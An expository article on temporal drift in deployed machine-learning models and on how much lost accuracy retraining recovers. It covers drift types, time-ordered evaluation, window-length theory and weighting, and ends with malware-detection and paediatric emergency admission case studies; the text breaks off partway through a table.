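# Retraining on recent data: when it recovers accuracy lost to temporal drift, and when it cannot

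## What temporal drift is and what retraining changes

Temporal drift is change over time in the data a deployed machine-learning model receives, compared with the data it was trained on. A supervised model is a rule fitted to past examples, each of which pairs an input (a payment, a patient's record, a software file) with a known outcome (fraud or no fraud, death or survival, malicious or harmless). The rule stays fixed after training, while customers, illnesses, prices and criminals keep changing, so after some months or years it often makes more mistakes than it did at launch. The usual remedy is retraining, which means fitting the model again on newer data and replacing the deployed version. How much accuracy retraining can recover depends on what has changed.

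### Kinds and shapes of drift

Suppose a payments company trained a classifier on last year's ten million payments, each labeled fraudulent or legitimate. Its inputs include the amount, the merchant's trade, the country and the hour. It outputs a probability of fraud, and the company blocks any payment whose probability exceeds a threshold. Last year one payment in a hundred was fraudulent.

Researchers classify drift by which part of the joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y has changed. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026), a comparison of how different neural networks hold up over time, describes the usual three types. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(X) changes while the relation P(Y|X) stays fixed. For example, a payment company signs up a chain of travel agencies, and large foreign payments grow from 5% to 15% of traffic, but each is no more likely to be fraudulent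 than before. In concept drift, P(Y|X) itself changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. This happens when thieves begin testing stolen cards on small grocery purchases, which were almost always harmless last year. In label shift, the share of each outcome P(Y) changes, as when a leak of card numbers raises fraud from 1% to 3% of payments but fraudulent payments look the same as before.

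The types of drift overlap. If fraud becomes more common but looks the same as before, then by Bayes' rule the probability of fraud rises for every payment, so P(Y|X) changes too. The odds of fraud for each payment rise by the same factor, the new overall odds divided by the old, which is about 3.06 for a rise from 1% to 3%. A payment that should have scored 20% last year should now score 43%. The ranking of payments stays the same, so label shift is much easier to repair than the grocery trick, which changes the ranking.

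Drift also varies in its timing. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), a survey, illustrates this with fraud. Abrupt drift happens overnight, as when a policy change sets off a wave of new tactics. Gradual drift happens as fraudsters adjust their methods over months, with no single week that looks alarming. Recurring drift returns on a calendar, as fraud patterns do around Black Friday. The survey also lists a slow, stepwise "incremental" drift, which for retraining behaves much like gradual drift. The timing affects how useful old examples are. After an abrupt change, nearly all of the company's labelled payments describe conditions that no longer hold, and only a few days' worth describe the new ones. Under gradual drift, last month's payments are slightly out of date and last year's more so. Under recurring drift, last November may be a better guide to this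 November than October is.

### Why a change in the inputs need not cost accuracy

A model that has learned the right relation over the whole range of inputs need not lose accuracy when the mix shifts within that range. The travel agencies do no harm if last year's data included enough large foreign payments to estimate their risk. Accuracy falls when the mix shifts towards inputs that the training data barely covered, where the model's predictions are close to guesses, or towards cases that are ambiguous for any model. Fresh examples improve predictions for the poorly covered inputs, but they don't make the ambiguous cases easier to predict.

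Many input features can shift without making a model worse. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on the earliest 60% of a public set of card transactions and tested it on four later windows of 59,054 payments each. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 input features had shifted by a statistically significant amount, and the share of fraud ranged from 3.13% to 4.32%. The classifier's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random fraud above a random legitimate payment, did not fall significantly in any window. This is partly because, with tens of thousands of payments per window, a significance test detects changes too small to matter, so the number of shifted features is a poor sign that a model has gotten worse. On the same payments, an unsupervised detector, which flags unusual payments without using fraud labels, did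 get worse. Its F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of fraud caught, fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the last.

### Measuring the loss in time order

To find out how its classifier ages, the company has to imitate deployment. It picks a cutoff date, trains only on payments from before that date, and tests on January, February, March and so on, each month separately and in order. Then it repeats the exercise with other cutoffs, so that one odd month does not decide the result. Holzinger and Colletti arrange such results in a grid they call a temporal drift matrix:

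$$M_{ij} = \text{performance of the model trained on all data up to period } i, \text{ tested on period } j$$

The diagonal holds scores on held-out data from the final training period. The cells with j later than i hold scores on data from later periods. Decay is the average of the diagonal minus the average of these future cells. Each row shows how one model's scores change as it ages. A column is more useful for deciding about retraining because it compares models of different ages on the same test data.

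The more common practice in machine learning is to shuffle all the examples and hold out a random portion. Shuffling hides drift because the model is tested on November payments after training on other payments from the same November, perhaps from the same gang. The resulting score estimates performance on more data from the same period, but the company needs an estimate for the next period. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) uses the term temporal bias for training data that is newer than the test data, and states that any claim about future performance requires splitting the data by time. According to *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of tabular data, random splits can give over-optimistic estimates and also change the ranking of the models, so a company that shuffles may deploy the wrong one.

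*Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) reports a wide gap for a fraud model, whose AUROC fell from 0.977 on validation data to 0.853 on a later period. Average precision, which summarises the share of flagged cases that are fraud across all thresholds, fell from 0.925 to 0.537. Fraud was rarer in the later period, which by itself lowers average precision, because a random ranking scores roughly the share of fraud. AUROC does not depend on that share, so its fall is better evidence that the ranking itself got worse.

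A time-ordered test can still mislead if it reports only a single average. The Elliptic dataset holds 46,564 labelled Bitcoin transactions in 49 time steps, and researchers usually train on the first 34 steps and report one F1 score for the remaining 15. Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, scored each step separately and found a near-total collapse after step 42, where the share of fraud drops from 11.6% to 0.3%. Maganti attributes this to label shift, because the decision boundary was fixed at the end of training and suits the earlier fraud rate. That explanation looks incomplete. Under pure label shift, a fixed threshold would still catch the same share of frauds, but precision would fall because there would be fewer frauds relative to false alarms. Maganti describes the reverse, with recall (the share of frauds caught) falling and precision holding up. The features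 of the frauds probably changed too. Maganti checked that the inputs were stable, but the check compared all transactions at once and would barely detect a change confined to 0.3% of them.

### How large the loss is

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) fitted four standard types of model to each of 32 datasets from hospital operations, weather, airlines and finance. They simulated 20,000 deployments for each of the 128 pairings. In each simulation, they trained the model on one year of data up to a random date, then compared its error at launch with its error after a random interval. Quality degraded in 91% of the pairings, even though they had chosen datasets without abrupt changes. That figure, which people still quote, counts pairings and doesn't measure the size of the loss, which ranged from slight to explosive. On one weather dataset, a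 ridge regression (a simple linear model) stayed accurate for years, while a neural network trained on the same data began to fail after a good first year. Some errors also rose and fell on a 365-day cycle, including errors in predicting flight delays and patient waiting times less than an hour ahead.

The other study, *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), is a benchmark of six prediction tasks with dated examples, including sorting school yearbook portraits by sex, predicting death in hospital, and tagging news headlines. It reports an average performance drop of 20% from data of the training period to later data. Its table for standard training shows smaller losses of 4 to 18.5 points, which average about 11.5 points, or roughly 15% in relative terms. Even 15% is on the high side for ordinary systems, because the benchmark includes only datasets with substantial drops and uses the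 cutoff date that produced the largest drop for each.

Later measurements are mostly more modest, and they vary a great deal by task. On the yearbook portraits Holzinger and Colletti found decays of about 7 to 14 points, with the most accurate networks losing the most. On sorting scientific papers by subject, most models lost only about 3 points of AUROC. In medicine, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, followed models that predict suicide attempts from the records of a Boston-area hospital system between 2005 and 2021. They measured ageing as

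$$\frac{\text{AUROC of a fresh model} - \text{AUROC of the old model}}{\text{AUROC of the fresh model} - 0.5}$$

with both models tested on the same year. Models trained on all the history available at the time had lost 5.1% after two years and 12.1% after eight. If the fresh model scores 0.80, the eight-year loss amounts to a fall to about 0.76. Models trained on a single year lost more than 17% over eight years.

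Vela and colleagues compared each model with its own performance at launch, while Xiong and colleagues compared each of their models with a newly trained replacement, so Xiong's percentages include only the loss that a replacement would undo. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, made a comparison similar to Xiong's for language models that summarise news. A model trained once, in January 2012, had a perplexity (average uncertainty about the next word, lower being better) 30% higher than that of a model updated every month.

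### Ways to update a model

The simplest response is recalibration, which corrects the output probabilities or the threshold and leaves the rest of the model alone. It suits label shift. After the card leak, the payments company only has to multiply every payment's odds of fraud by 3.06, and it needs only enough recent labels to estimate the new share of fraud. Recalibration doesn't help against the grocery trick, because the model ranks payments wrongly and moving the threshold does not reorder them. It also fails when outcomes are too rare. One time step of the Bitcoin data contains three frauds among 960 transactions, which is too few to set a threshold reliably.

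An incremental update adjusts the existing model a little with each new labelled example or batch. Madaan and colleagues fine-tuned sequentially, starting each month's training from the previous month's parameters and using only the new month's articles. This takes little compute and no archive of old data, but the model may lose what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Madaan and colleagues also tried two methods that use no new data, averaging older versions of a model and extrapolating the trend in its parameters. Neither consistently beat deploying the latest version.

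A full refit trains the model from scratch, and the main decision is which past data to include. A sliding window covers, say, the latest twelve months of payments, while full history includes every payment the company has ever labelled. The window discards outdated examples but leaves fewer to train on, a trade-off Vela and colleagues describe as one between "recent enough" and "large enough" data. When they trained a neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, its errors varied more with the seasons and peaked higher. The right window length depends on how fast the world is changing, and there is theoretical work on this relation.

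### Which part of the loss newer data can repair

Suppose the payments classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 at launch and 0.88 by the autumn. The company trains a new model on autumn payments, and it scores 0.93 on other autumn payments. Of the lost 0.07, 0.05 is then recoverable loss, the part recovered by training a new model on current data. Retraining does not recover the remaining 0.02, because fraud has become harder to tell from honest spending.

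Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, write the same division as an identity for log-loss, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities:

$$\text{log-loss} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{now}}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)\big) + H\big(p_{\text{now}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The KL term measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true current ones, and it shrinks to zero as the two converge. The H term is the uncertainty that remains even when the true probabilities are known. For example, if photographs are labelled "dog" or "cat" by coin toss, no amount of training, even on recent data, will let a model predict the labels.

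Splitting an actual loss this way is harder because the true probabilities are unknown, so a freshly trained model has to stand in for them. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) divides the old model's accuracy on a later period by that of a model trained on the later period. Around 1970 in the yearbook portraits, one model scored 99% on its own period and 77% on the years that followed. That 77% was about 90% of the retrained model's accuracy, which implies that the retrained model scored about 86%. Retraining could therefore recover about 9 of the 22 points lost, but not the other 13.

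Yao and colleagues got a more favorable result on the same collection of portraits. They trained on a mixture of all periods, as a random split would, and tested on the years after 1970. Accuracy was 94.6%, compared with 82.0% for a model trained only on the past. Mixed training closed roughly four-fifths or more of the gap on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, predicting hospital readmission, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 57.2%. The two portrait results cover different years and use different models. The benchmark's test set also contains every example from the later years, so the mixed training data may overlap with it, which would inflate the recovery.

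So the share of lost accuracy that retraining can recover depends on the fresh model used as the standard, and in particular on how much current data that model was trained on. A company that retrains has only the labels that have arrived so far, and some of the lost accuracy may not be recoverable with any number of labels. The question for every deployed model is which part of its loss newer data can repair, and how quickly that data must arrive.

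## How newer data repairs a model, and the limit set by the speed of change

When the payments company retrains, it chooses from a large family of classifiers the one that makes the fewest mistakes on past payments. That classifier will do well today if each candidate's error rate on the training data is close to its error rate on today's payments. The two rates can differ by chance or because the training data is old.

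Chance affects the observed error rate because the training data is only a sample. A classifier that misjudges 10% of payments will typically make 7 to 13 mistakes on 100 payments and 970 to 1,030 on 10,000, so the observed rate is off by about 3 percentage points in the small sample and 0.3 in the large one. This gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, where r is the number of examples. It is wider for a classifier chosen as the best of many than for a single classifier, because some candidates in a large family look good by luck.

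The age of the data matters because older data followed different patterns. If a candidate model has a low error rate on last year's fraud, that rate is accurate for last year's payments but a poor guide to the model's error rate today. Adding more payments from last year does not close the gap between the two error rates.

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, call the two gaps statistical error and drift error. Suppose that together they come to at most ε for every candidate. The winner's observed error rate is no higher than that of the truly best candidate, and both observed rates lie within ε of the truth, so the winner is at most 2ε worse than the best. With the factor of two folded into the constants, the model trained on the latest r examples satisfies

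$$\text{error}(\text{model}_r) \;\le\; \text{error}(\text{best candidate now}) + \frac{C}{\sqrt r} + D(r)$$

The first term is the best error that this family of models can achieve on today's data, and refitting does not lower it. C measures how flexible the family is. For a yes/no classifier, it grows like √ν, where ν is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. D(r), the drift error, is the largest difference between any model's error rate today and its error rate at any past moment in the window, taken over all models in the family. It never shrinks as the window reaches further back.

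Retraining helps by reducing D. Suppose C = 1 and the drift error grows by one millionth with each example of age. A model trained on 6,300 examples, the newest of which is 100,000 examples old, has a statistical error of 0.013 and a drift error of 0.106. A refit on the latest 6,300 examples has the same statistical error and a drift error of 0.006. Both models had the same amount of data, so the gain comes entirely from using newer data.

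### The best window when drift is steady

If every additional example adds Δ to the drift error, the company should choose r to minimise

$$f(r) = \frac{C}{\sqrt r} + \Delta r$$

Setting the derivative $-\tfrac{C}{2} r^{-3/2} + \Delta$ to zero gives

$$r^* = \left(\frac{C}{2\Delta}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad f(r^*) \approx 1.89\, C^{2/3}\Delta^{1/3}$$

With C = 1 and Δ = 0.000001, the best window is about 6,300 examples and the excess error, the amount by which the model falls short of the best candidate, is about 0.019. If drift is ten times faster, the best window shrinks to about 1,360 examples and the excess error rises to 0.041. Other windows do worse:

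| Window (examples) | Excess error, Δ = 0.000001 | Excess error, Δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 1,360 | 0.028 | 0.041 |
| 6,300 | 0.019 | 0.076 |
| 25,000 | 0.031 | 0.256 |
| 100,000 | 0.103 | over 1 |

Under the slower drift, windows of 100 and 100,000 examples are almost equally bad, because the first is too small and the second contains data that is too old. So training on only the latest data and training on everything can both be wrong for the same model at the same time. But the error curve is fairly flat around its minimum. A window twice the best length gives about 14% more excess error, and a window half the best length gives about 11% more. A company that knows the speed of drift only roughly can still choose a decent window.

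More flexible models need longer training windows. Multiplying C by ten makes the best window 4.6 times longer and raises the lowest achievable excess error by the same factor. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, found this pattern in stock returns. They predicted the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016 with a linear model trained on the latest 64 months and two random forests, one trained on the same 64 months and the other on all the history. During the period's three recessions, the linear model beat the full-history forest in more than half of the industries.

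### A floor that refitting does not pass

Under steady drift, the minimum excess error depends only on C and Δ. Ten more years of archived data would not lower it, and neither would retraining sooner, because the calculation already assumes a refit on data up to the present. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, contrasts this with the case of no drift, where the error goes to zero as examples accumulate. Because the minimum scales with the cube root of Δ, halving it requires drift that is eight times slower per example.

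Because Δ is measured per example, it depends on how fast the company collects labels as well as how fast the world changes. Suppose the drift error grows by 0.001 a day. With 1,000 labelled payments a day, Δ is 0.000001, the best window covers about six days, and the floor is 0.019. With 100 a day, Δ is 0.00001, the best window covers fewer payments but about fourteen days, and the floor is 0.041. A large processor can therefore track the same criminals more closely than a small one using the same software.

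In the worst case, no learning method can get below the floor by more than a constant factor. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that for any method and any limit on how far the data may have drifted at each age, some sequence of distributions within that limit gives the method, with probability at least one in eight, an excess error of the same order as the best trade-off. They trace the cube-root law for steady drift to theoretical work of the 1990s. The error can be lower when changes do not accumulate. In an example they construct, the correct labels change by Δ at every step, but the changes alternate between two small regions, so no past distribution is more than Δ away from the present one. The whole history is then usable, and the excess error settles near Δ. Drift in a constant, predictable direction would also leave room for improvement by extrapolation, though extrapolation did not reliably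 help the language models of Madaan and colleagues.

The cube-root law also depends on assumptions about noise. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) covers the case in which each label's probability of being wrong stays below a fixed limit under one half, so no case is close to a coin toss. There the excess error scales with √Δ and the window with 1/√Δ. For Δ = 0.000001, ignoring constants, the excess error is about 0.001 with 1,000 examples, compared with 0.01 with 10,000 under the cube-root law. Without ambiguous cases, it takes fewer examples to tell good candidate models from bad ones. Fraud detection probably does not meet this condition, since some stolen-card payments look exactly like honest ones.

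Some drift does not make old data harmful. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) studies models that predict a number and are scored by squared error, and it separates changes in how well models score from changes in which model is best. If the outcomes simply become noisier, every candidate's error rises by the same amount and the best candidate stays the same. If the mix of inputs changes but the same linear relation holds throughout, the best linear model also stays the same. In both cases the full history is the right training set, yet D(r) grows, so relying on it would lead to discarding useful data. When the best model does change, the excess error grows with the square of that change, so small changes add little. With one parameter to fit and a steady drift of 0.000001 per example, the paper's analysis suggests a horizon of the order of 10,000 examples and an excess error of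 about 0.0001, while the cruder bound gives 1,000 examples and 0.001. A company that shortens its window every time a drift statistic rises is probably discarding useful examples.

### What the derivation takes for granted

The calculation needs enough recent labeled examples, and rare outcomes require more of them than r suggests. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a window of 6,300 payments contains 63 frauds. For a classifier that catches 80% of fraud, the catch rate measured on those 63 cases would typically be off by 5 percentage points. Late labels add to the problem because the newest examples the company can train on are already old.

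Drift must also be slow compared with the arrival of data. With C = 1, a drift of about 0.00015 per example puts the floor at 0.10, with a best window of only 225 examples. With drift that fast, a refit model still beats an old one, but its accuracy is ten percentage points below that of the best classifier in its family.

Finally, the next period must resemble the last one. The formula describes the model's error at the moment of training, but the model will work on later payments. Each further example served adds another Δ, which is one reason the interval between refits matters. A sudden change breaks the assumption altogether. Baby, Han and colleagues, whose method appears below, note that when the new data is very unlike anything before it, every algorithm incurs an error proportional to the difference.

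After a sudden change, the only useful cutoff for training data is the date of the change. If the old data has a drift error of V and n examples have arrived since the change, training on those n alone is better once their sampling error, C/√n, falls below V, which happens when n exceeds (C/V)². With C = 1, dropping the old data is better after about 400 new examples if V is 0.05, but only after 10,000 if V is 0.01.

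*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) tests a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal inputs and flags those it rebuilds badly. The experimenters trained it with windows of 100, 500, 800, 1,000 and 2,000 examples before the data changed. The window of 2,000 adapted more slowly than the window of 100 but ended up with higher performance. The window of 1,000 had the second-best performance, clearly below that of the 2,000 window, but adapted with a much shorter delay. The experimenters chose an ensemble whose members use windows of different lengths, between 1,000 and 3,000.

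### Choosing the window without knowing the speed of drift

The company could easily apply this if it knew Δ, but it cannot measure Δ directly. Mazzetto and Upfal note that earlier algorithms needed a limit on the drift in advance, and that in 2019 Hanneke and Yang posed the problem of doing without one. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm solves this problem by comparing windows.

The algorithm starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window. Before each doubling, it finds the candidate whose error rate differs most between the latest r examples and the latest 2r. Doubling the window cuts the statistical error by a known factor and raises the drift error by at most the true difference between the two windows. So if the measured difference is no more than chance would produce, the longer window is at least as good, up to the precision of the guarantee. The algorithm attributes differences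 up to 4S(r) to chance, where S(r) is C/√r plus small terms for confidence. When the difference exceeds that limit, it stops and returns r. A difference that large implies that somewhere in the last 2r examples the distribution was further than S(r) from today's, and every longer window would include that part of the data.

For a yes/no classifier, the company can measure the difference by taking the latest 2r examples, reversing the labels of the newer half, and training a classifier on all of them. If both halves follow the same rule, the reversed labels contradict the others and the classifier does no better than a coin toss. If the rule has changed, one classifier can fit both the older labels and the reversed newer ones, and its accuracy measures how much has changed.

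The resulting guarantee, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

$$\text{excess error} = O\!\left(\min_{r \le T}\left[\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{r}} + \max_{t<r}\lVert P_T - P_{T-t}\rVert + \sqrt{\frac{\log(\log(r+1)/\delta)}{r}}\,\right]\right)$$

Here T is the number of examples available, P_T is today's distribution, and P_{T−t} is the distribution t examples ago. The bars stand for the largest difference in any candidate's error rate between the two distributions. The algorithm does as well, up to a constant factor, as someone who knew the drift and chose the best window. The last term is the small extra error from not knowing the drift. If the data has not drifted at all, the algorithm keeps almost all the examples and matches ordinary training.

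The constant factor is fairly large, though. In the steady example with C = 1 and Δ = 0.000001, the difference between the latest r and the latest 2r examples is about Δr/2. Without sampling noise and the confidence terms, the algorithm keeps doubling the window until r = 65,536, ten times the best window, where f(r) is 0.069 compared with 0.019 at the best window. The rule gets the scaling right, so its window shrinks when drift speeds up, but a practitioner would want to tune the limit of 4 on past data. The algorithm also reacts to the harmless changes that Brock and Nagler describe. For a squared penalty, a rise in noise alone makes the two windows differ, and the algorithm would cut the window for no benefit.

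The method also needs a training run for each comparison, which means up to 16 runs to choose one window from a history of 100,000 examples. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby and colleagues) reduces this computation, but its error bound is larger by a factor of order log n for n examples. For neural networks, *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (Baby, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids the repeated fits by keeping a small set of models running side by side, each started at a different time. The number of models grows only with the logarithm of the running time. The start times are arranged so that, after a change, at least one running model has trained on a quarter or more of the data since the change and on nothing older. The method then estimates each model's present accuracy on recent held-out examples, using the same doubling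 test to decide how far back those examples may go. It deploys either the most accurate model or a weighted combination. In experiments on image and text data, this consistently improved the accuracy of the underlying learning algorithms.

Mazzetto's follow-up also removes the need to fix C beforehand. Its task is simpler: estimating the current share of each item in a changing list, such as each product's share of purchases from an online shop. If most purchases fall on a few of the shop's thousands of products, the statistical error is smaller than the size of the catalogue suggests, so a shorter window is enough. The algorithm estimates this error from the purchases, and it works even if the catalogue changes.

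Capponi and colleagues choose the type of model and the window together. They train many combinations, compare them in pairs on recent data, and eliminate the losers, choosing the look-back period separately for each comparison. On the industry portfolios, the winners reached an out-of-sample R² (the share of squared returns that the forecast explains) of 0.049, which is 14% better than the best fixed window. They stress the gains in recessions, but the gain was clear only in the 1990 recession, when the method scored 0.027, against 0.009 for the shortest fixed window and negative values for the longer ones. In the other two recessions, a long fixed window was nearly as good, scoring 0.117 against the method's 0.125 in 2001 and 0.039 against 0.041 in 2008.

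### Weighting old examples instead of dropping them

A sliding window gives each example full weight until it leaves the window, then none. An alternative is to reduce an example's weight gradually as it ages. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, analyse such schemes using the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights when the weights add up to one. Equal weights on r examples give an effective size of r. Weights that halve every 1,000 examples give about 2,900, however long the archive is. The effective size replaces r in the statistical error, and the drift error depends on how the weights are spread over the past.

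Gradual forgetting by itself has no great advantage over a sliding window. Weights that halve every 1,000 examples give the data an average age of about 1,440 examples. A sliding window of 2,900 examples has practically the same average age and effective size, so the two should perform about equally under steady drift. To do better, the weighting must use information other than age.

Jain and Shenoy (2022) of Google, in *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning*, observe that different content ages at different speeds. On social media, some topics stay the same for years and others vanish in a week. They train a small helper network that weights each example by both its content and its age, using a mix of 16 fixed decay rates. Training alternates between two steps: the main model trains on the weighted examples, then the helper adjusts its weights to reduce the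 main model's error on data from just after the training period. Training takes 1.2 to 1.5 times as long per pass through the data.

Their largest test used 39 million photographs from 2004 to 2014, each of which the model had to assign to one of 712 regions of the world. They trained on about four and a half years of data, used the next six months to guide the helper, and tested on the following five years without further updates. Ordinary training got 45.9% right in the first test year and 41.0% in the fifth. The weighted model got 49.1% and 47.2%, so it started higher and lost accuracy more slowly. *Learning the importance of training data under concept drift* (Jain and Shenoy, 2024), a post on Google's research blog, gives a headline figure of up to 15% relative gain in accuracy.

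That figure compares the method with no weighting in the fifth year after training. The gain over the nearest competing method that year was 8.8%. A company that retrains every year would use each model only in its first year, when the gain over ordinary training was 6.7%. The method also beat ordinary training by roughly three points on each of five tasks from the benchmark of Yao and colleagues, although a rival that blends pairs of training examples scored higher on the yearbook portraits, 83.7% against 82.8%. Even so, a first-year gain of three points on a hard task is worthwhile for at most 50% more computation. A comparison of simpler variants suggests that each part of the weighting scheme contributed to the gain. A single rate of decay beat equal weights, a mixture of rates did better, and letting the mixture depend on the photograph did best.

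In *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025) study when each pattern of weights is right. They model drift as many small random disturbances around a common distribution. If sampling noise is much larger than the disturbances, the best choice is to pool all the data equally. If the disturbances dominate, the best weights depend on how the disturbances persist. In one case the weights decline exponentially with age. In another, the newest period gets a fixed share of the weight and the other periods in the window split the rest equally. Old data stays useful here because conditions vary around a fixed centre instead of moving steadily away from it. Jeong and colleagues fit a blend of the three patterns to past data, and it predicted stock market volatility and the length of New York taxi rides better than the standard weightings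 did.

Baranovski (2026), *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, examines how much older tests should count when past test results are used to choose which model to deploy, and shows how much the best weighting can vary between two ordinary datasets. In US earnings data from 1975 to 2025, the best single predictor of a worker's wage changed permanently from sex to education in 1983. With 2,000 workers a year, using only the latest test picked up the change fastest, while weighting all tests equally kept choosing sex until 1990. With 100 workers a year or fewer, a single test was so noisy that using only the latest one did three to four times worse than halving a test's weight every five years.

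Flight delays gave the opposite result, with equal weights doing best at 250 or more flights a month. The hour of departure was the best predictor in 137 of 186 months. In the other months another predictor led by a small margin, usually for a month or two, so choosing by the latest test repeatedly favored a predictor that was about to lose its lead. Weights that halved every five periods were never the worst choice on either dataset, but with 250 flights a month they did 2.4 times worse than the best rate of decay. How to find that rate from the data is still an open problem. Baranovski also tried weighting the flight tests by calendar month, in case the pattern was seasonal, but this did no better than equal weights.

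## What retraining has recovered in practice

Several research groups have measured how much lost performance retraining recovers by testing two copies of a model on the same later months of real data, one frozen at launch and one retrained on a schedule. The share of the loss recovered is the retrained copy's lead over the frozen copy, divided by the frozen copy's decline since launch. This share can exceed 100%, because the retrained copy often learns from more examples as well as newer ones. It also depends on the metric, sometimes more than on the retraining schedule.

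### Malware detection

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, followed a malware detector through BODMAS, a public collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless Windows programs dated August 2019 to September 2020. The detector, a long series of small decision trees, learned from the first three months. Canale set its threshold on the training data so that it would flag 0.1% of harmless programs, then scored each of the eleven following months separately. A second version went through the same months with a refit every month. Six of the eleven months came out as follows ("new families" are groups of related malware absent from the first three months):

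| Month | Malware from new families | Detected, frozen | False alarms, frozen | Detected, refitted | False alarms, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2019 | 1.3% | 97.8% | 0.05% | 97.8% | 0.05% |
| Jan 2020 | 1.8% | 98.5% | 0.35% | 99.1% | 0.34% |
| Feb 2020 | 2.3% | 98.6% | 0.62% | 95.9% | 0.03% |
| May 2020 | 11.9% | 97.6% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 0.08% |
| Jul 2020 | 18.1% | 96.2% | 0.06% | 99.5% | 0.19% |
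| Sep 2020 | 11.7% | 96.2% | 0.10% | 99.5% | 0.12% |

In the last two months the frozen detector caught 96.2% of malware, down from 97.8% in its first month, and the refitted one caught 99.5%. Refitting gained 3.3 points, about twice the 1.6 points the frozen detector had lost. The additional gain probably comes from extra training data. If the refits kept the earlier months, the last of them had thirteen months of examples, while the frozen detector had three.

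The frozen detector's AUROC never fell below 0.9986, so a team watching only AUROC would have missed the drift. AUROC averages over every pairing of a malicious program with a harmless one, whereas the threshold depends on the highest-scoring thousandth of harmless programs. In February 2020 the frozen detector flagged 0.62% of harmless programs instead of 0.1%. A company that scans a million harmless files a day would get 6,200 false alarms instead of 1,000. Even if the extra 0.52% had outscored every piece of malware, AUROC would have dropped by only about 0.005.

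Unfamiliar harmless software can cause such a jump. In another experiment, Canale tested detectors on harmless programs built with a set of programming tools missing from the training data. A neural network that reads a file's raw bytes gave 18% of these programs a score above 0.999, and it caught no malware at any threshold that kept false alarms at 1% or below. A tree-based model that reads structural features still caught 99.2% of malware at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The BODMAS detector was also tree-based, so new tools would probably have affected it less than they affected the network.

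Refitting did less for false alarms than for detection. In January the refitted detector's false-alarm rate was almost the same as the frozen one's, 0.34% against 0.35%, perhaps because the unusual programs arrived that month and no earlier data contained them. In February the refit cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.03%, but detection fell from 98.6% to 95.9%. Raising the frozen detector's threshold would also have lowered both rates, so the February figures do not show that the refit ranked programs better. The smallest rates are also noisy. BODMAS has about 5,500 harmless programs a month on average, so 0.03% is one or two programs and 0.12% is six or seven.

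New families explain part of the fall in detection. Depending on the month, the frozen detector caught 70% to 96% of malware from families absent from its training data and 97% to 99% of malware from known families. In September 2020 it caught 89% of new-family malware, which made up 11.7% of all malware, so new families account for about 1.3 of the 3.8 percentage points it missed. The other 2.5 points came from known families, whose newer members had presumably changed.

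Over a shorter period, there may be no lost accuracy to recover. Canale also tested the raw-byte network on four months of SOREL-20M, a much larger malware collection. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught between 99.85% and 99.96% of malware throughout.

### Hospital admissions

Emergency departments want to know early how many of their patients will need a bed. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, used 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Western Australia between July 2018 and June 2024. Their model combines decision trees, neural networks and logistic regression to estimate each child's probability of admission from what the triage nurse records on arrival. They trained it on the first year of data, then simulated ten retraining schedules over the next five years, ranging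 from weekly to never. They measured AUROC and bed error, which is the gap between a day's actual admissions and the forecast made by adding up the admission probabilities of all the children who arrived that day. Actual admissions averaged about 38 a day.

The frozen model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. The AUROC of the model refitted weekly fell from 0.851 to 0.838, so refitting recovered about three-quarters of the loss. Refitting also prevented the increase in bed error, which rose from 2.73 to 10.6 beds for the frozen model but fell from 2.47 to 1.78 for the weekly model.

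Most of the performance loss dates from January 2022, around the time of Western Australia's largest COVID-19 wave. A classifier could easily distinguish visits from 2022 to 2024 from those of the first training year, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. The relation between admission and the triage score, the presenting complaint and repeat visits also changed, which is concept drift. The frozen model then underpredicted admissions, most of all for the children it rated as high-risk. A higher admission rate explains only part of the shortfall. The rate rose from 19.4% in late 2018 to 20.9% in 2024, which at 184 visits a day is fewer than three extra admissions daily.

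| Refit every | Mean AUROC, five years | Mean bed error, five years |
|---|---|---|
| Week | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Fortnight | 0.843 | 2.61 |
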